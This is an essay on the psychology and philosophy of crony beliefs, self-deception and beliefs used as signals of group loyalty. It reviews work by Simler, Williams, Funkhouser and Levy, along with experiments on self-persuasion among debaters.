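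She could nod and forget about the subject if it came up only once, but it comes up most weeks and leads to others, such as bonuses, taxes and strikes. To lie successfully, she would have to invent an opinion on each of these and keep them consistent. It would be less work to come to share her colleagues' view and say what she thinks.

Her colleagues also see her every day. Simler argues that people are always watching for inconsistent statements, whereas crony beliefs are very hard to detect and almost impossible to prove. He infers that people will usually believe their biggest and most important fictions.

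Lying might be easier for the teacher if the new belief conflicts with what she already thinks. If she had few opinions about business, she could adopt the belief easily. If she had taught economics for years and thought that competition sets most salaries, she would have to revise many other beliefs or live with a contradiction. The contradiction could make her look insincere even if she believed every word.

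Finally, the teacher does not hire executives or set their pay, so she loses nothing by being wrong. If she sat on a company's board, she might offer too little and lose a good candidate. Simler's contrasting example is an employee who has to stay friendly with a coworker who keeps betraying them. Believing that the coworker is nice would be dangerous, and pretending to believe it is much safer.

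Simler does not say how to weigh these factors, and he did not test them. He also omits the option of keeping quiet, which requires neither a lie nor a false belief. The teacher could say nothing at lunch, unless her colleagues expect everyone to join in.

The teacher has to choose between lying and self-deception only because their own judgment conflicts with the view that would win approval. Someone who has good evidence that executives are overpaid can just say so. This makes it hard to accept Simler's remark that crony beliefs are deceptive by definition, because he also allows that they can be true. A person who holds a true belief to win approval doesn't mislead anyone about the subject, though they may mislead people about their reasons.

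Simler sees a continuum between sincere crony beliefs and outright lies, with half-hearted beliefs, lip service and exaggeration in between. The teacher might begin by exaggerating a mild doubt about bonuses and, a year later, no longer notice that she is exaggerating. Simler adds that people are willing to ignore their crony beliefs when acting on them would be inconvenient. If so, even a belief that would be dangerous to act on may do its holder little harm.

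### Expecting a reward without knowing it

The philosopher Daniel Williams defends an academic version of the idea in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021). He argues that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect those beliefs to have good effects on how others behave. He notes that other people often reward beliefs that lack good support and punish reasonable ones. He uses the hypothesis to explain several things that psychologists usually treat separately, including the reasons people invent for their own choices and their flattering views of themselves.

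On this account, nobody decides to believe something because it will be popular. Williams compares the process to buying a Rolex, which people may do to impress others without ever thinking of it that way, in *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. The programme's notes also describe a classic experiment in which people chose between identical items of clothing. Their choices depended on where each item lay in the row, but they denied this and mentioned things like the texture. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not that a wish for approval is among the causes they overlook.

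Williams thinks people can talk themselves into a belief only if they can find plausible-sounding reasons for it. He calls this the rationalisation constraint. The teacher could persuade herself that executives earn too much, because plenty of articles argue that they do, but she could not persuade herself that they work for nothing, however much her colleagues wanted her to.

In a post for Cardiff University, *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), Williams contrasts his view with an older tradition that explains self-deception by its emotional benefits to the believer, such as a protected self-image or a sense of control. Explanations that appeal to wishful thinking belong to this tradition, as does Caplan's account of voters who believe what feels good. If the reward comes from other people, the belief need not be comforting. For example, someone who joins a congregation that often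 preaches about hell may come to believe in hell and be terrified by it.

Like Simler, Williams would change which beliefs communities reward. He is less hopeful about removing emotional motives for self-deception, because he thinks reality will always be painful.

A belief often both feels good and impresses other people. People enjoy thinking they are talented, for example, and it also helps them in job interviews. Scientific American reports that psychologists were slow to test Trivers's idea partly because most of them thought self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people overrate themselves. To separate the comfort of a belief from its social reward, a researcher has to give some people an audience and others none, while keeping the belief equally comforting for both groups.

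### Experiments on persuading others

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) studied 288 people who had taken an intelligence test. Half of them learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of a group of four, and could win money for an accurate estimate. Half of each group finishes in the top two, so well-calibrated estimates would average 50%. The people who expected to persuade someone averaged 62%, and the others averaged 58%.

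That difference was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when one very pessimistic person in the comparison group was excluded. But the gap was larger in a follow-up with 400 people, at 61% against 54%. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other motives, such as guilt about lying or a wish to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

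They then tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Before the interviews, a computer drew a coloured ball for each contestant. The chance of a black ball was 75% for those in the top two and 25% for the others, so some contestants got misleading news by luck. For each percentage point that luck added to a contestant's confidence, the interviewers' estimate of that contestant rose by about a third of a point. Some of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number contestants claimed aloud, so the interviewers seem to have responded to manner as well as words.

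One result fits Trivers's theory badly. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected private confidence to matter more when interviewers had taken a short tutorial on spotting lies. With those interviewers, the estimated effect of confidence was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Cause and effect are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrate overconfident people and underrate underconfident ones. Trivers would expect this, but people may also become overconfident because others overrate them. The experiment with the coloured balls rules out that second explanation, because luck had nothing to do with how impressive a contestant was.

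Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to overestimate their test performance when they expected to persuade others that they had done well. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way likely to bring good news, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. Searching this way can let people deceive themselves without first knowing the truth. The effect on confidence was small, less than one answer on a scale from 0 to 31. Participants made their case in writing, so the confident ones can't have succeeded by looking less nervous.

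Confidence in one's own ability is a rather special kind of belief. To study opinions about the world, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and answered questions in private just before they spoke.

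One motion expressed regret that the EU had introduced freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. A high percentage would help the proposing side. Debaters also estimated the probability that proposing teams would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. The question excluded their own debate so that their opinion of their own skill would not affect the answer. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

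Before the debaters knew their sides, future proposers and opponents gave the same average answers to factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, proposers rated factual claims that favoured their side as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than opponents did. They were also 6 points more confident that proposing teams would win in other debates. When the debaters divided money between charities, the two groups' choices showed no clear difference before the debate and a small one afterwards.

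An hour of listening to the other side did not close the gaps, which were then 5 points for facts and 8 for confidence. Most of the factual gap remained the next day. Everyone knew that the organisers had assigned sides at random, so debaters could not have taken their assignment as a hint about which side was right.

In the two online tournaments, the prize was sometimes €5 and sometimes €50. The factual gap was about 8 points either way. The confidence gap fell from 9 points to 5 at €50, which could be chance. If the debaters had only been pretending, the larger prize should have led some of them to stop. However, even at €50 the bias lowered their expected winnings by only about €2, so they had little to gain by stopping. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that personal stakes keep beliefs accurate, because debaters saw the size of the prize only when they reached the questions,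 after they had prepared.

Debaters with more years of practice than average had a smaller factual gap, about 4 points against 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased in their confidence. The tournaments' adjudicators, who are experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias and somewhat overestimated the factual gap, so knowing about self-persuasion evidently does not prevent it.

### Motive or by-product

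Debaters might become convinced because conviction helps them win, as Trivers thought. Or they might spend 15 minutes looking for arguments for one side, find more for that side, and forget to account for their one-sided search. In the second case, self-persuasion is only a by-product of preparing to argue.

Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for both explanations. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for about 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Adjudicators also gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit their side, but the evidence for this was weak. The researchers say their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

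In an older experiment by Linda Babcock and others, pairs of people argued over a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned them afterwards. So having a side seems to affect how people take in evidence, which fits the by-product explanation but does not rule out a motive. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found an effect about half as large. The average effect among the debaters was about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies, so laboratory results probably exaggerate how much people persuade themselves elsewhere.

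A larger reward does not always produce more belief. In a 1959 study, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On an 11-point scale, the people who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a comparison group did, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good excuse for lying and $1 was not, so people who got $1 felt better if they believed what they had said.

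The groups were small, and participants gave their ratings after the persuading was over, when belief could no longer help them persuade anyone. Still, the study suggests another way the teacher could end up agreeing with her colleagues. She might say that executives are overpaid without believing it, to be polite and win their approval, and then come to believe it because she does not want to think of herself as a liar.

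### Persuasion and group loyalty

The experiments show that people who are about to argue for a claim can sincerely come to believe it more, sometimes within minutes. Crony beliefs are supposed to work somewhat differently. A debating adjudicator rewards a good speech regardless of what the speaker believes. The teacher does not have to convince her colleagues that executives are overpaid, because they already agree, but they may care a good deal whether she means what she says.

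This difference could make self-persuasion more or less likely. People who want to pass as sincere among close colleagues have more reason to believe what they say than debaters do. But they may rarely need to argue for an opinion that everyone around them shares, and if self-persuasion is a by-product of preparing arguments, they will persuade themselves less. If so, members who argue the group's position to outsiders should become more convinced than those who stay quiet, even if both want the group's approval equally.

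Debaters also switch sides between rounds, while people may stay in a political party for decades. Schwardmann and colleagues leave open how lasting goals, such as those that come from belonging to a group or party, affect beliefs. They did find that debaters whose politics matched the proposing side thought facts favouring it were almost 5 points more likely to be true. That difference was about two-thirds as large as the gap between the assigned sides. But the debaters' politics weren't assigned at random, so the difference could come from what left-wing and right-wing debaters had read before the tournament.

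Researchers could isolate the effect of approval on belief by randomly assigning people to groups that last for months and approve of opposite answers to the same question. Everyone would see the same evidence, know that their group's approved answer was chosen at random, and never have to argue for it. If the groups' private estimates still drifted apart when members were paid for accuracy, the wish for approval would be the most likely cause.

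## Beliefs as signals of group loyalty

When the teacher agrees with her colleagues that executives are overpaid, she tells them something about herself, and they may treat her better for it. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, argues that some beliefs exist because they affect other people in this way. On his account, such a belief is literally a signal, in the same sense as a bird's song or the bright colours of a poison dart frog.

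### Why people believe costly signals

A deer's limp shows a wolf that the deer will be easy to catch, but the deer gains nothing by showing this. Biologists call the limp a cue. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a signal differs from a cue in that it benefits the sender. A belief can also reveal information without being a signal. Someone who thinks a certain goalkeeper is underrated probably follows football, but looking like a fan need not be their reason for holding that opinion.

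Senders often have a motive to mislead, so receivers need some reason to trust them. Sometimes both want the same thing, as when one person points to where another has left their keys. Some signals are nearly impossible to fake, such as the size of a nightclub bouncer's biceps. Others are harder for dishonest senders to send than for honest ones. Education may partly work like this. Boring exams, the example used in the discussion with Williams on Hear This Idea, can show employers that a student is conscientious because less conscientious students find it hard to keep studying for them.

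The same reasoning applies to a group that wants to know which newcomers it can rely on. Suppose that 60 out of 100 newcomers are committed to the group and 40 are hangers-on, who enjoy the company but would leave if the group needed their help. Membership is worth 10 to each newcomer, and the group accepts anyone who professes a claim that outsiders find ridiculous. A committed newcomer loses 4 by professing it, because most of their friends already belong. A hanger-on would lose 12, because their friends and job are elsewhere. Joining therefore leaves a committed newcomer 10 − 4 = 6 better off, but would leave a hanger-on 2 worse off. Only the committed profess the claim, so anyone who hears a newcomer do so can raise their estimate that this person is committed from 60% to 100%.

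If the claim is so ordinary that everyone loses 1 by professing it, both types gain 9 overall and profess it. The group learns nothing, so its estimate stays at 60%. It also learns nothing if everyone would lose more than 10 by professing the claim, because then nobody will do so.

The two types can also differ in how much they value membership. If professing the claim costs everyone 8, and membership is worth 10 to the committed but only 5 to hangers-on, again only the committed will profess it. *Explaining costly religious practices* applies this idea to the collection in a church service, where people watch one another give and belonging to the congregation is worth more to some than to others. Similarly, *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* attributes the survival of painful rituals to committed members, who estimate the cost as high but see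 greater benefits in taking part, especially supernatural ones.

*The origin and function of arbitrary signals* (Wernerfelt, 2024) models signals whose senders all suffer the same disapproval from outsiders. Each sender's payoff is the satisfaction of supporting a cause, plus the value of joining its other supporters, minus this penalty. Wernerfelt concludes that the penalty can be neither too small nor too large. It also shrinks as more people send the signal, because fewer outsiders are left to disapprove, so a signal can lose its meaning by becoming popular. His example is long hair on men, which expressed a rejection of social norms in the 1960s but was simply fashionable by the 1970s, when many conservatives wore it too.

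People can sometimes avoid the penalty by making the claim only where outsiders won't hear. Suppose 10 of the 40 hangers-on do this in a private chat and the group cannot tell who they are. Then 70 people profess the claim and 60 of them are committed, so the group can still be about 86% confident that each is committed. Warning signals in animals can also work despite some fakes. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes much like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators avoid both as long as coral snakes are common.

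### Funkhouser's conditions

The simple version of Funkhouser's theory in *Thoughts for Sale* (Cardiff University, 2022) is that other people detect our beliefs, care about them and treat us differently because of them. As a result, some beliefs spread because they are popular, make the believer look confident or show which group the believer belongs to, whether or not they are accurate. He suggests that someone might deny that humans are changing the climate because this shows they are a committed Republican, or believe in the Trinity because it shows they are a Christian.

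These three conditions are not enough to make a belief a signal. The biologist who accepts evolution because of the evidence, and whose friends approve, meets all three. In the longer paper, Funkhouser therefore adds that a signal must have been selected or designed to communicate information. For beliefs, this means that people differ in what they believe, they keep beliefs or pass them on, and the beliefs that earn them better treatment last longer or spread further. Genes can contribute, for example by giving people a general tendency to think well of themselves, but Funkhouser thinks that most belief signals come from culture and individual learning.

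A belief can serve as a signal only if others can detect it, and many animals cannot detect beliefs. They respond only to physical features, such as a colour or a rattle. Some animals can also recognise that another animal has a goal. Gorillas, for instance, can use eye contact to draw an experimenter's attention to a latch they want opened. Humans also attribute beliefs to one another, including false ones. Funkhouser argues that as animals get better at detecting what causes behaviour, more things can become signals, including beliefs once others can detect them.

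He thinks few of the beliefs that others can detect become signals. Memories of particular events and opinions about the best way home from work are unlikely to, because people rarely discuss them and they reveal little about the person. A belief also won't become a signal if something easier or more credible, such as wearing a red hat, would send the same signal, or if acting on the belief would harm its holder too much. And the audience has to benefit from paying attention, or it will learn to ignore the belief.

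Funkhouser describes several ways a belief can become a signal, and only one of them requires people to adopt the belief in order to signal. People may also more prominently display a belief they already hold, or exaggerate it until others notice. Or people who dislike being associated with a group may drop one of its beliefs, leaving it mostly to those who welcome the association. A belief that someone accepted on good evidence could therefore become a signal later because of what other people did.

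Funkhouser is finishing a book that extends the theory to other mental states and to signals that people send to themselves. The book also covers flattering beliefs about oneself and beliefs that make a person look cooperative. He arrived at the theory partly through Trivers's work on self-deception. He noticed that a belief can change how others treat the person who holds it, even if they never share it. For example, an employer might be impressed that a teacher thinks she is excellent, while suspecting that she is merely good.

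### Shibboleths and strategic absurdities

Simler had applied a similar idea to religion four years before *Crony Beliefs*, in Melting Asphalt's *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths*. A shibboleth is a word or custom that group members use to recognise outsiders, who get it wrong. Simler considers beliefs in talking animals, virgin births and reincarnation "crazy", and argues that this makes them useful. Because anyone might accept a sensible belief, only crazy ones can distinguish the members of a community.

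He compares this with supporting a baseball team. There is no substantive reason to prefer the A's to the Dodgers, so supporting the local team shows loyalty to the place. If the Dodgers gave $100 to anyone who wore their clothing, wearing it would show only that a person wanted the money.

The comparison suggests that a belief need not be crazy to identify a group's members. Nobody thinks it is crazy to support the A's, yet doing so still identifies people from the area. A group can recognise its members by any belief that others have no particular reason to hold. However, a belief that outsiders ridicule might help the group tell which members are committed.

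Simler gives two reasons why a group can maintain such beliefs. First, most of them make no concrete predictions. For example, no test of the bread and wine could show that transubstantiation (their conversion into the body and blood of Christ) has not happened. Second, some communities punish both people who hold wrong beliefs and anyone who doesn't help punish them. Simler thinks that a community that does both can come to believe almost anything. He adds that many religious beliefs, such as the belief that members should treat one another with respect, are not shibboleths.

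In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities* (2022), Williams proposes that groups often embrace beliefs that outsiders view as absurd because doing so lets members signal their commitment. In Wernerfelt's summary, members show this commitment by being willing to absorb punishment from outsiders. Outsiders' ridicule corresponds to the penalty of 4 or 12 in the earlier example. The ridicule may also make the believer more dependable afterwards, since someone whom other groups would reject has fewer places to go.

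Some evidence suggests that people who profess fringe beliefs face social penalties for it. *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?* (Mus, Bor and Petersen, 2022) cites research on the discussion website Reddit, where users active in conspiracy communities received more negative replies than users who never took part in them. It also cites research finding that people who share conspiracy theories expect others to think badly of them and exclude them.

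The same explanation can apply on either side of politics. Wernerfelt applies it to the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 American election, which he regards mainly as a way to declare allegiance to Trump's movement. A commentary in UnHerd suggests that activists for causes such as Black Lives Matter may use unpopular slogans for the same reason. Many politicians will voice support for a cause while it is in fashion, but one who repeats a slogan that most voters dislike is more likely to stay loyal when the fashion passes. However, the activists may simply misjudge how the slogan sounds to everyone else.

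Williams's hypothesis explains why a group might have some absurd belief, but not why it has a particular one. *The "developmental hypothesis" of belief acquisition* (Evolving Thoughts, 2014) attributes the choice mostly to historical accident. That may be right, but it makes Williams's hypothesis harder to test, because almost any strange belief would fit it.

### Four social jobs

Besides proving a member's loyalty to a group, a belief can help members recognise one another, act together, or win over people who disagree. People would probably behave differently depending on which purpose a belief serves.

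| Job | What the belief does | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Proving loyalty | Shows how much a person would give up for the group | People profess it even where hostile outsiders can hear, and it becomes less useful once outsiders stop minding |
| Identifying members | Shows who belongs | A cheap, arbitrary belief works as well as a costly one, and people use it most among strangers |
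| Coordinating a coalition | Helps members settle on the same plan | People adopt it when they expect others to, and switch together when the plan changes |
| Persuading others | Brings listeners round to the same view | People choose the most plausible version and direct it at those who don't yet agree |

Suppose some residents oppose a new phone mast and say its signal causes cancer. One of them meets an undecided neighbour who is a doctor. She would have a better chance of persuading him by talking about the view from his garden. If she mentions cancer anyway while other members of the group are listening, she may be proving her loyalty to them. But she may also believe the claim and think he ought to know, so one conversation is weak evidence of her motive.

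If the residents only need to recognise one another, they would do better to avoid the doctor's ridicule by using what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls covert signals, which are clear to insiders and which others hardly notice. Going unnoticed matters most to people whose identity puts them at risk. However, a covert signal would prove little about loyalty, because outsiders who miss it cannot punish anyone for it.

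To coordinate, the residents need to agree on something they can act on, such as the belief that the council will vote in June. A vague phrase like "protect our street" can also help by uniting people who worry about cancer with people who worry about house prices. Such a phrase would be less useful for testing loyalty, because anybody could accept it.

In the conversation on Hear This Idea, Williams suggests four features for recognising a belief that works as a signal. The belief should be specific to a group, in that outsiders have little reason to hold it. Its holders should advertise it widely, and it should be most prominent among the people with the greatest incentive to show loyalty. It should also have "strange functional properties", meaning that it has little influence on the holder's other beliefs and actions. He thinks no single feature would be enough, but a belief with all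 four would probably be a signal.

The third feature is the most useful for separating loyalty from identification. A founder of the residents' group and someone who joined last week both have reason to signal membership, but only the newcomer has to prove their loyalty. Williams therefore expects people of low status in a group to be more prone to such beliefs. He also suggests that the beliefs may be more common among men, citing some evidence that men prefer groups and women prefer one-to-one relationships. This suggestion seems much weaker, because a man can prefer groups without being insecure about his place in one.

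For the fourth feature, Williams gives the example of Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory linking senior Democrats to child trafficking in the basement of a pizzeria in Washington, D.C. It had tens of thousands of supporters, yet apparently only one of them called the police or went to look. Most just left one-star reviews online. He makes a similar point about religious people who believe that certain acts lead to eternal punishment and commit them without much worry. These cases suggest that the belief does not guide behaviour in the usual way, but they could also mean that people have little confidence in the belief or expect somebody else to act. The inaction over Pizzagate is also evidence against coordination, at least for any action beyond writing reviews.

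Mus, Bor and Petersen ran one of the few direct tests in this area. If conspiracy theories are good signals of group membership, people should be quicker to sort speakers into camps when the speakers endorse them. The researchers showed American participants photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, each with a statement about the environment. Half the men wanted more done to protect it, and half wanted less. Some participants saw these positions with an ordinary justification and others with a conspiratorial one. Afterwards, all the participants had to remember who had said what.

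People tend to confuse speakers they have mentally put in the same category, so participants' mistakes show how they sorted the men. In the first of two large experiments, with 1,147 participants, people sorted the men by environmental position whether or not the statements were conspiratorial. The effect size was 0.15 with ordinary statements and 0.10 with conspiratorial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants sorted the men less by race when the statements were conspiratorial, as Mus and colleagues had predicted. But across both experiments, with 2,462 participants in total, there was no evidence that conspiratorial statements made people sort the men more by environmental position.

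The contrast between the statements was fairly mild: in a preliminary test, the conspiratorial ones were rated 5.4 on average for how conspiratorial they seemed, and the ordinary ones 4.4. Every statement also began by making the speaker's position clear, so a conspiracy theory may have added little. More importantly, participants only had to recognise which side each man was on, not decide which man would stay loyal if his side became unpopular. The results count against the idea that extreme claims are better for identifying members, but they hardly bear on whether such claims prove loyalty. To test that, researchers could ask committed environmentalists or sceptics which of two allies they would trust with something valuable.

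### Whether beliefs or assertions do the signalling

Unlike a peacock's tail, a belief is invisible to other people. In the numerical example, outsiders penalise people for what they say and the group rewards them for it, whether or not they believe it. Wernerfelt accepts this and says it does not matter whether people who deny the 2020 election result believe what they say. Williams, however, assumes that the beliefs are genuine.

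Clearly, people can signal allegiance by saying something they don't believe. Williams mentions a poll that asked American Democrats to choose between Trump's re-election in 2020 and a giant meteor that would extinguish all human life. They chose the meteor by 62% to 38%, and he thinks almost none of those who chose it meant it.

Funkhouser replies that anyone can assert something, just as anyone can put on a shirt or a necklace, so sensible listeners look beyond a person's words to their actions, their consistency and what else they seem to believe. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* also holds that members of a community closely monitor the beliefs that express one another's identity. If listeners are this careful, a person who really believes the claim has an advantage over one who only says it, for the same reasons that lying is difficult in general.

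Funkhouser says that the chemistry which gives an animal its colour is not a signal, because other animals detect only the colour. A critic could use the same reasoning against his theory and say that an assertion is a signal but the belief behind it is not. Funkhouser's answer is that people attribute beliefs to one another and respond to those, whereas animals never think about pigments. This can be tested by seeing whether people treat a speaker differently after learning that he was only joking or following orders. If they do, they are responding to the belief they attribute to him and not just to his words.

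Whether people believe the positions they use to signal loyalty probably depends on the audience, because Funkhouser expects genuine belief only where lying about one's beliefs or wearing the group's hat would not be enough. Someone who posts a slogan to strangers can get the social reward without believing it.

Porot and Mandelbaum argue in *Belief* that signalling cannot be the only thing that drives belief. To adopt the beliefs a group rewards, people must first have accurate beliefs about what it rewards. Most beliefs, such as those about which coffee shops are open, also have little to do with any group. Funkhouser would agree, since he thinks few beliefs are signals. More fundamentally, Porot and Mandelbaum object that signalling theories treat beliefs as public objects. In their view, beliefs are representations in the mind that are caused by perception and lead to inferences and actions.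 A defender could reply that a private state can persist because of how people respond to its visible effects, but would then need to explain how those responses affect the believer's mind, which signalling theory does not itself do.

### Claims that members do not find absurd

Members of a group rarely think their own beliefs are ridiculous. Williams's hypothesis allows for this, since it requires only that outsiders think so. But a person who doesn't expect ridicule is not showing a willingness to put up with it. Someone who grows up in a town where everyone shares the belief might never meet an outsider who objects, and then they lose nothing by professing it. Simler himself says that most people have the religion they were raised in, and that any other reasons they give usually explain very little. If so, a religious belief is better evidence of someone's upbringing than of their commitment.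 It should be stronger evidence of commitment in a convert, who may have lost friends over it.

The signal could still work if people did not foresee that professing the belief would annoy their friends outside the group. People with little commitment to the group would stop professing it once they found this out, while committed members would continue. After a few years, most of those who still professed it would be committed, though none of them had set out to prove their commitment. This would be an example of Funkhouser's process in which the set of believers changes.

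Lie-Panis and Dessalles (2022), in *Runaway signals*, point out that all the members of a group sometimes join in a ruinous display, for instance during a war, which standard models of signalling have difficulty explaining. If uncommitted members take part too, participation cannot show who is committed, though it may still distinguish the group from its enemies. Or people may take part because they expect to be punished if they don't, in which case the display is mainly evidence of fear.

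### Half-beliefs and signals to oneself

The philosopher Neil Levy finds Funkhouser's case persuasive but too narrow. In *Showing our seams* (2018), he objects that it leaves out beliefs that are signals to oneself, and states that fall short of full belief but still work as signals.

A signal to oneself has no outside audience. Someone who has just given up smoking might believe that she has unusual willpower, tell nobody, and find it easier to refuse a cigarette. Funkhouser has since allowed, in the 2021 paper, that beliefs can be signals to oneself, with benefits such as motivation and self-esteem, and his book will cover them. This makes his theory more complete but harder to test. Williams expects people to advertise signalling beliefs, so a belief that someone keeps to herself would normally count as evidence against a social explanation. If the belief could instead be a signal to herself,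 that evidence is much weaker.

Half-beliefs are a more serious difficulty, because they may often serve people better than full beliefs. A Pizzagate supporter who half believed the theory could post about it with some feeling and win other supporters' approval without ever having to confront anyone in a restaurant. A full believer would have felt obliged to act, at considerable risk. Funkhouser's reasoning implies that people should fully believe only when a less burdensome substitute would fail, and half-belief looks like a good substitute whenever the audience cannot check what someone does in private.

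Levy also thinks that these half-beliefs are more plausibly a distinct psychological kind than the beliefs Funkhouser picks out. Funkhouser still regards beliefs that work as signals as full beliefs, since they affect how people vote and whom they trust. The two views differ on what to expect when acting on the belief comes to require a sacrifice. A full believer should usually make the sacrifice or reconsider the belief, while someone with a half-belief may do neither and go on professing it.

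## Whether identity beliefs are a separate kind of belief

Suppose a man gives talks for a flat-earth society and then flies from Sydney to Santiago. The usual flat-earth map has the North Pole at its centre, which puts the two cities about 25,000 kilometres apart, more than twice the real distance. An airliner would need over a day to fly that far. Yet he asks a friend to meet him 13 hours after take-off, which is about how long the flight would take on a round Earth.

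A group member who professes the group's belief may have a special kind of belief that they use only among other members, an ordinary belief whose implications they haven't worked out, or no such belief at all. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, the philosopher Evan Westra calls people who think the word "belief" covers more than one kind of mental state "splitters", and those who think it covers only one "lumpers". The dispute matters for crony beliefs because, if beliefs that express a person's identity were a separate kind that doesn't respond to evidence, showing that a person identifies with a belief would also show that they have stopped checking it.

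### Splitting belief in two

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, compares the word "belief" to "jade", which people applied to two different minerals long before chemists could tell them apart. He calls one of the two attitudes that "belief" covers factual belief. It guides a person's actions in every setting where it is relevant, and it tends to disappear when they meet evidence against it. People also rely on factual beliefs when they reason about imagined situations. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will imagine it sinking, because they believe that marble sinks, but they will not come to believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea.

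Van Leeuwen calls the other attitude religious credence. People take their credences as a guide to how they ought to behave, but mostly act on them in particular settings. He cites research on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as real and powerful when they build tombs or interpret dreams, but at other times treat death as total annihilation. People also freely add details to their credences. Religious specialists among the Kwaio make up new details about the ancestors, whereas people don't invent details about ordinary matters, such as whether the almonds in their cupboard are roasted. Finally, credences depend on special authorities. In a study of people who left cults, a conflict of values set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases, for example when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally.

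Despite the name, a religious credence need not be about a god. A history student who misread a textbook may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may hold the same claim as a credence. The content of a belief alone doesn't show which attitude a person has, and Van Leeuwen allows that credences can be true and factual beliefs can be false.

Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, instead divides beliefs by how the mind stores them. People use their intuitive beliefs freely as premises, without thinking about where they got them. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it. For example, a Christian may believe intuitively that the unity of the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost is a holy mystery, and so believe reflectively that the three are one. The Christian will affirm the doctrine but not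 combine it freely with everyday facts. Sperber thinks this caution is sensible, because someone who reasoned from a half-understood claim as if it were ordinary fact could contradict themselves without noticing.

Reflective beliefs need not involve identity. One of Sperber's examples is the belief that a glass of wine a day is good for the heart, which a person might accept because scientists say so. He also grants that people often turn reflective beliefs into intuitive ones. Someone told by a railway employee that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 will probably just add the time to what they know. A flat Earth is about as easy to understand as a train time, so Sperber's point about half-understood claims explains belief in the creed better than belief in a flat Earth.

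Westra takes no side on how many kinds of belief there are. He argues that people use two concepts when they think about one another's beliefs. They use the epistemic concept to track what someone takes to be true, which helps them predict what that person will do, and the symbolic concept to track the person's social identity. One of his examples is Sally, a character in a test for young children, who leaves a marble in a basket and does not see someone move it to a box. If Sally looked in the box, observers would conclude that they had been wrong about what she believed. Another example is George, who told an interviewer from *The Daily Show* in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president and running the military. Westra expects that George's fellow believers would accuse him of disloyalty if he admitted that Trump was not running the government.

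Some of Westra's evidence comes from a study of adults and children aged five to ten. Both groups said only one person can be right when two people disagree about a fact, such as whether germs are large or small. They were more willing to say both could be right about questions like whether God can perform miracles.

### Insincerity and thin content

Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, argues that more familiar explanations cover most of the odd cases. One is that people do not mean what they say. Some survey respondents answer insincerely to support their side, and others to amuse themselves. *Belief and the failure to act or infer* describes a survey in which Levy and his colleagues included a conspiracy theory they had made up, that the Canadian military was breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons. Of the 104 people who agreed with it, 68% also said that man-made global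 warming is a hoax, compared with 14% of the other 940 participants. About a third of those who called global warming a hoax had therefore also endorsed the raccoon theory. Some of them may agree with whatever a survey puts to them, but their answers would still be poor evidence of what they believe.

Levy also cites researchers who judged that 55% of the people who said they believed the Pizzagate theory were probably insincere. Such insincerity would help explain why hardly any of them acted on it, without invoking half-beliefs.

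Levy's other explanation is that people can sincerely believe something without knowing what follows from it. Many people who accept evolution know little more than that all life has a common ancestor, and reason about living things in ways that contradict the theory. Similarly, laypeople who believe in the Trinity leave it to priests and theologians to work out what the doctrine implies. People who defer to experts can also have a good reason to ignore contrary evidence, because they expect the experts to have taken it into account.

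One piece of evidence that identity beliefs are a separate kind is that Christians in one study were more likely to bid in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days. This might suggest that their religious beliefs are inactive during the week, but Levy replies that people often need a reminder before they act on a complicated belief. Levy's earlier article *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* surveys evidence that beliefs about non-religious facts depend on context in the same way.

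The idea of a flat Earth is simple, so thin content cannot explain the man's travel plans. Levy thinks that some people who profess a flat Earth are joking, some sincerely believe it and even run tests, and others are what he calls shmelievers. Shmelievers begin by playing with an idea because it is fun, become absorbed, and forget that they are playing. If they ask themselves whether they really believe it, they think of a more modest claim that they do believe. For example, someone who says that an election was stolen may remember that several people have been charged with illegal voting, feel reassured, and go back to the more exciting claim.

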